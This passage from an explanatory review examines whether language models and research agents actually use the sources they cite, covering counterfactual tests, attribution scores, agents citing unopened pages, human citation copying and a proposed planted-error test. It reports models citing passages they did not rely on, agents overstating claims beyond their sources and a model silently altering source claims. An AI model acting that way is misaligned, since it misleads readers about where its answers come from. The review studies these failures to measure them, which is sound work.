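Evidence from inside a model makes word matching a more plausible cause. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts made it add a citation. A match between a name in the question and the same name in the document had a large effect. The model's representation of the answer was not among the parts with the largest effect. Van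 Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can produce a citation by shallow matching, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

### Changing the fact in the document

Abbas and colleagues tested the causal condition more directly. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the model the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

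In one test, the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the correct date, 1037, but cited two of the altered passages. In another test, the same model repeated the claim in its altered passages that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the date was obviously wrong.

Six open-weight models with up to about 15 billion parameters gave between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of their classifiable answers from memory. The rate generally rose with size among the five Qwen models. The four largest of the six cited a passage for 89 to 100 percent of the answers they gave from memory, so a citation was almost no help in telling where an answer came from.

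The rates depend on details of the test. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true date in a heading. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. The rate also varied with the size of the change, from 4.6 percent when they moved dates by two to five years to 16.3 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Smaller changes make the test fairer, because rejecting an impossible date is good judgement.

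The entailment model that Abbas and colleagues used to check whether citations supported the answers did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation works well for ordinary pages but less well for their own test, because none of the 35 passages cited for the Qwen model's remembered answers still contained the number it gave. A good checker should have rejected those citations, so the result is partly evidence that the checker was weak. With an unaltered page about Berlin, however, even a perfect checker would accept the citation, because the page would support the remembered answer.

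A model can also use a source for an answer it could produce without one. The same Qwen model could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

### Counterfactual attribution scores

Another approach is to remove a document and see how much less likely the claim becomes. Dongxin Guo defines the counterfactual attribution score of document $d$ for claim $c$ as

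$$\text{CAS}(d, c) = P(c \mid d \text{ present}) - P(c \mid d \text{ removed})$$

and treats a document as a cause if its score is above 0.15. The probabilities below are invented.

| Document | Present | Removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only test report on a new battery | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| A page that names Berlin as the capital | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| One of ten copies of a press release | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

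The score works well for the battery report but fails for Berlin, because even if the model had read the page, it would give the same answer from memory without it. The score also fails for the press release, where each of the ten copies scores almost nothing because the other nine remain, even though together they determined the answer. A low score is therefore weak evidence of post-rationalization. Changing the document, as Abbas and colleagues did, can settle the Berlin case. If the page is changed to name Bonn and the model answers "Bonn", it was using the page.

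Guo reports that the score identified causal documents with 87.2 percent precision, compared with 70.4 percent for the better of two rival methods. The text of the thesis puts this lead at 18.9 points, but the figures in its table differ by 16.8. Guo attributes about half of the lead to answers that the model could also give from memory and about a third to documents that repeat one another. This is surprising because removing a single document changes little in either case.

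### What frontier agents open

All the models in these tests are small except Command R+, which dates from 2024. The evidence on frontier systems is less direct. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett measured how often two agents opened the pages they cited, using 65 reports from each, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026). The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 95 of 496 cited documents (19 percent), and the one running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2 percent). Each agent wrote about two thirds of its reports without opening any page.

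Citing an unopened page can still be faithful. The search snippet comes from the page and may have supplied the statement, so all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions could hold. But Luna's snippets had a median length of 585 characters, and most readers would assume the agent had seen more of its source than that.

Reading more of the source can change what an agent writes. Singha Roy and colleagues gave agents the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, or both. An AI judge then rated whether the main claims were more decisive than the cited documents justified.

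| What the agent received | Luna, overstated claims | Sonnet 5, overstated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Opening the originals helped only modestly unless the agent also had instructions on how to use them. This supports the historians' view that readers who have access to a document still need to evaluate it critically.

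A model may also override a document that it has read. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that when institutional-style documents made a conflicting claim, a Claude Sonnet model failed to relay about one in three of them as written. The study tested reporting, not citation, but a model that silently corrected a source and then cited it would misrepresent that source to readers.

### Citing originals second-hand

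A model that has read only a summary can still cite the original, because summaries usually name their sources. By scholarly convention, a writer who knows Smith's 1950 study only from Jones's 2001 book should cite "Smith 1950, as cited in Jones 2001". The reader then knows where the finding was first published and whose account the writer relied on.

Many scholars seem not to read the sources they cite. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how many from misprints in reference lists. Like historians, they reasoned that a shared mistake suggests a shared source. Two authors are very unlikely to make the same error in the same digit of a page number by chance, so a repeated misprint was probably copied from someone else's list.

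They studied a famous physics paper with 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained misprints, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most popular one appeared 78 times. If everyone who introduced a new misprint had read the paper and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers among citing authors would be

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct misprints and $T$ the total. More detailed models gave 22 and 17 percent, so Simkin and Roychowdhury settled on about 20 percent. Their definition of a reader was generous, since it included anyone who had consulted the paper or another trusted source when writing the reference. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a fuller study of twelve well-known papers, concluded that authors had copied 70 to 90 percent of citations, and *Theory of citing* (2011) gives the same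 range.

An author can read a paper and still copy the reference from elsewhere. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that this must be rare, because copying a reference used to take as much effort as writing it from the original, and someone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the mistake. Their argument is weaker now that software fills in references automatically. The method also works only for famous papers, whose findings authors may know from textbooks. The 20 percent is best read as a rough estimate of how many authors took the reference from a reliable source, not of how many understood the paper.

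Research agents can cite second-hand too. In one system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, the agent that writes the report works from other agents' one-page notes and a list of web addresses, so it can cite a trial report that only another agent has opened. The citation may be faithful for the system as a whole, much as a professor can rely on an assistant's notes. But if the agent that took the notes read only a news story that mentioned the trial, no agent in the system has read the original.

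### A planted-error test

A similar method could show how often models cite an original source while relying on a secondary one. The design described here is only a proposal. The closest published work is a security paper, *CiteShade* (Fuzheng Guo, 2026), which found that a false answer from one source can appear under a citation to another source that doesn't support it.

Researchers would invent trials, so that the model couldn't know the results from training, and write a report and a news story about each one. They would put one plausible error in the story but not in the report. For example, the report might list 4,000 patients and the story 4,300. The model could open both and would have to answer a question about the trial.

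| Figure in the answer | Source cited | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | The report | The agent used the original |
| 4,300 | The story | The agent used the summary and disclosed it |
| 4,300 | The report | The agent used the summary and cited the original |
| 4,000 | The story | The agent used the original but linked the wrong page |

As in Khan and Bhuyan's study, the researchers should repeat each question without the planted error and subtract:

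$$U = P(\text{error under original} \mid \text{error planted}) - P(\text{error under original} \mid \text{no error planted})$$

If the false figure appears under a citation to the report in 30 of 200 answers, and in none of the 200 control answers, then $U$ is 15 percent. If another 20 answers give the false figure and cite the story, the agent disclosed its real source in only 20 of the 50 answers where the false figure shows that it used the story.

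An ordinary check of whether the cited source supports the claim would also catch those 30 citations, because the report contradicts them. The test is meant to estimate what happens when the story is accurate. An agent that takes figures from a flawed story and cites the report probably does the same with an accurate story, and then every citation passes the ordinary check.

The earlier experiments suggest some precautions. Researchers should change the figure everywhere the summary appears, including its title and search snippet, and keep the error small enough to be believable. They should count only citations attached to the altered claim. They should also check the agent's log, because an agent might open both pages, take the figure from the story and cite the report by mistake. For real trials, which a model may remember, they could put a different false figure in each document. An answer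 of 4,300 would then suggest that the model used the story, 3,700 the report and 4,000 its memory. Researchers should run these tests in a closed collection of pages so that the false figures never reach the public.

Developers could adopt the scholars' rule without waiting for such a test. An agent's software already records which pages it opened, so it could label a citation "as cited in" the review whenever the agent had opened the review but not the trial report. The log can't show whether a page the agent opened influenced the sentence. Finding that out requires an experiment that changes the page.
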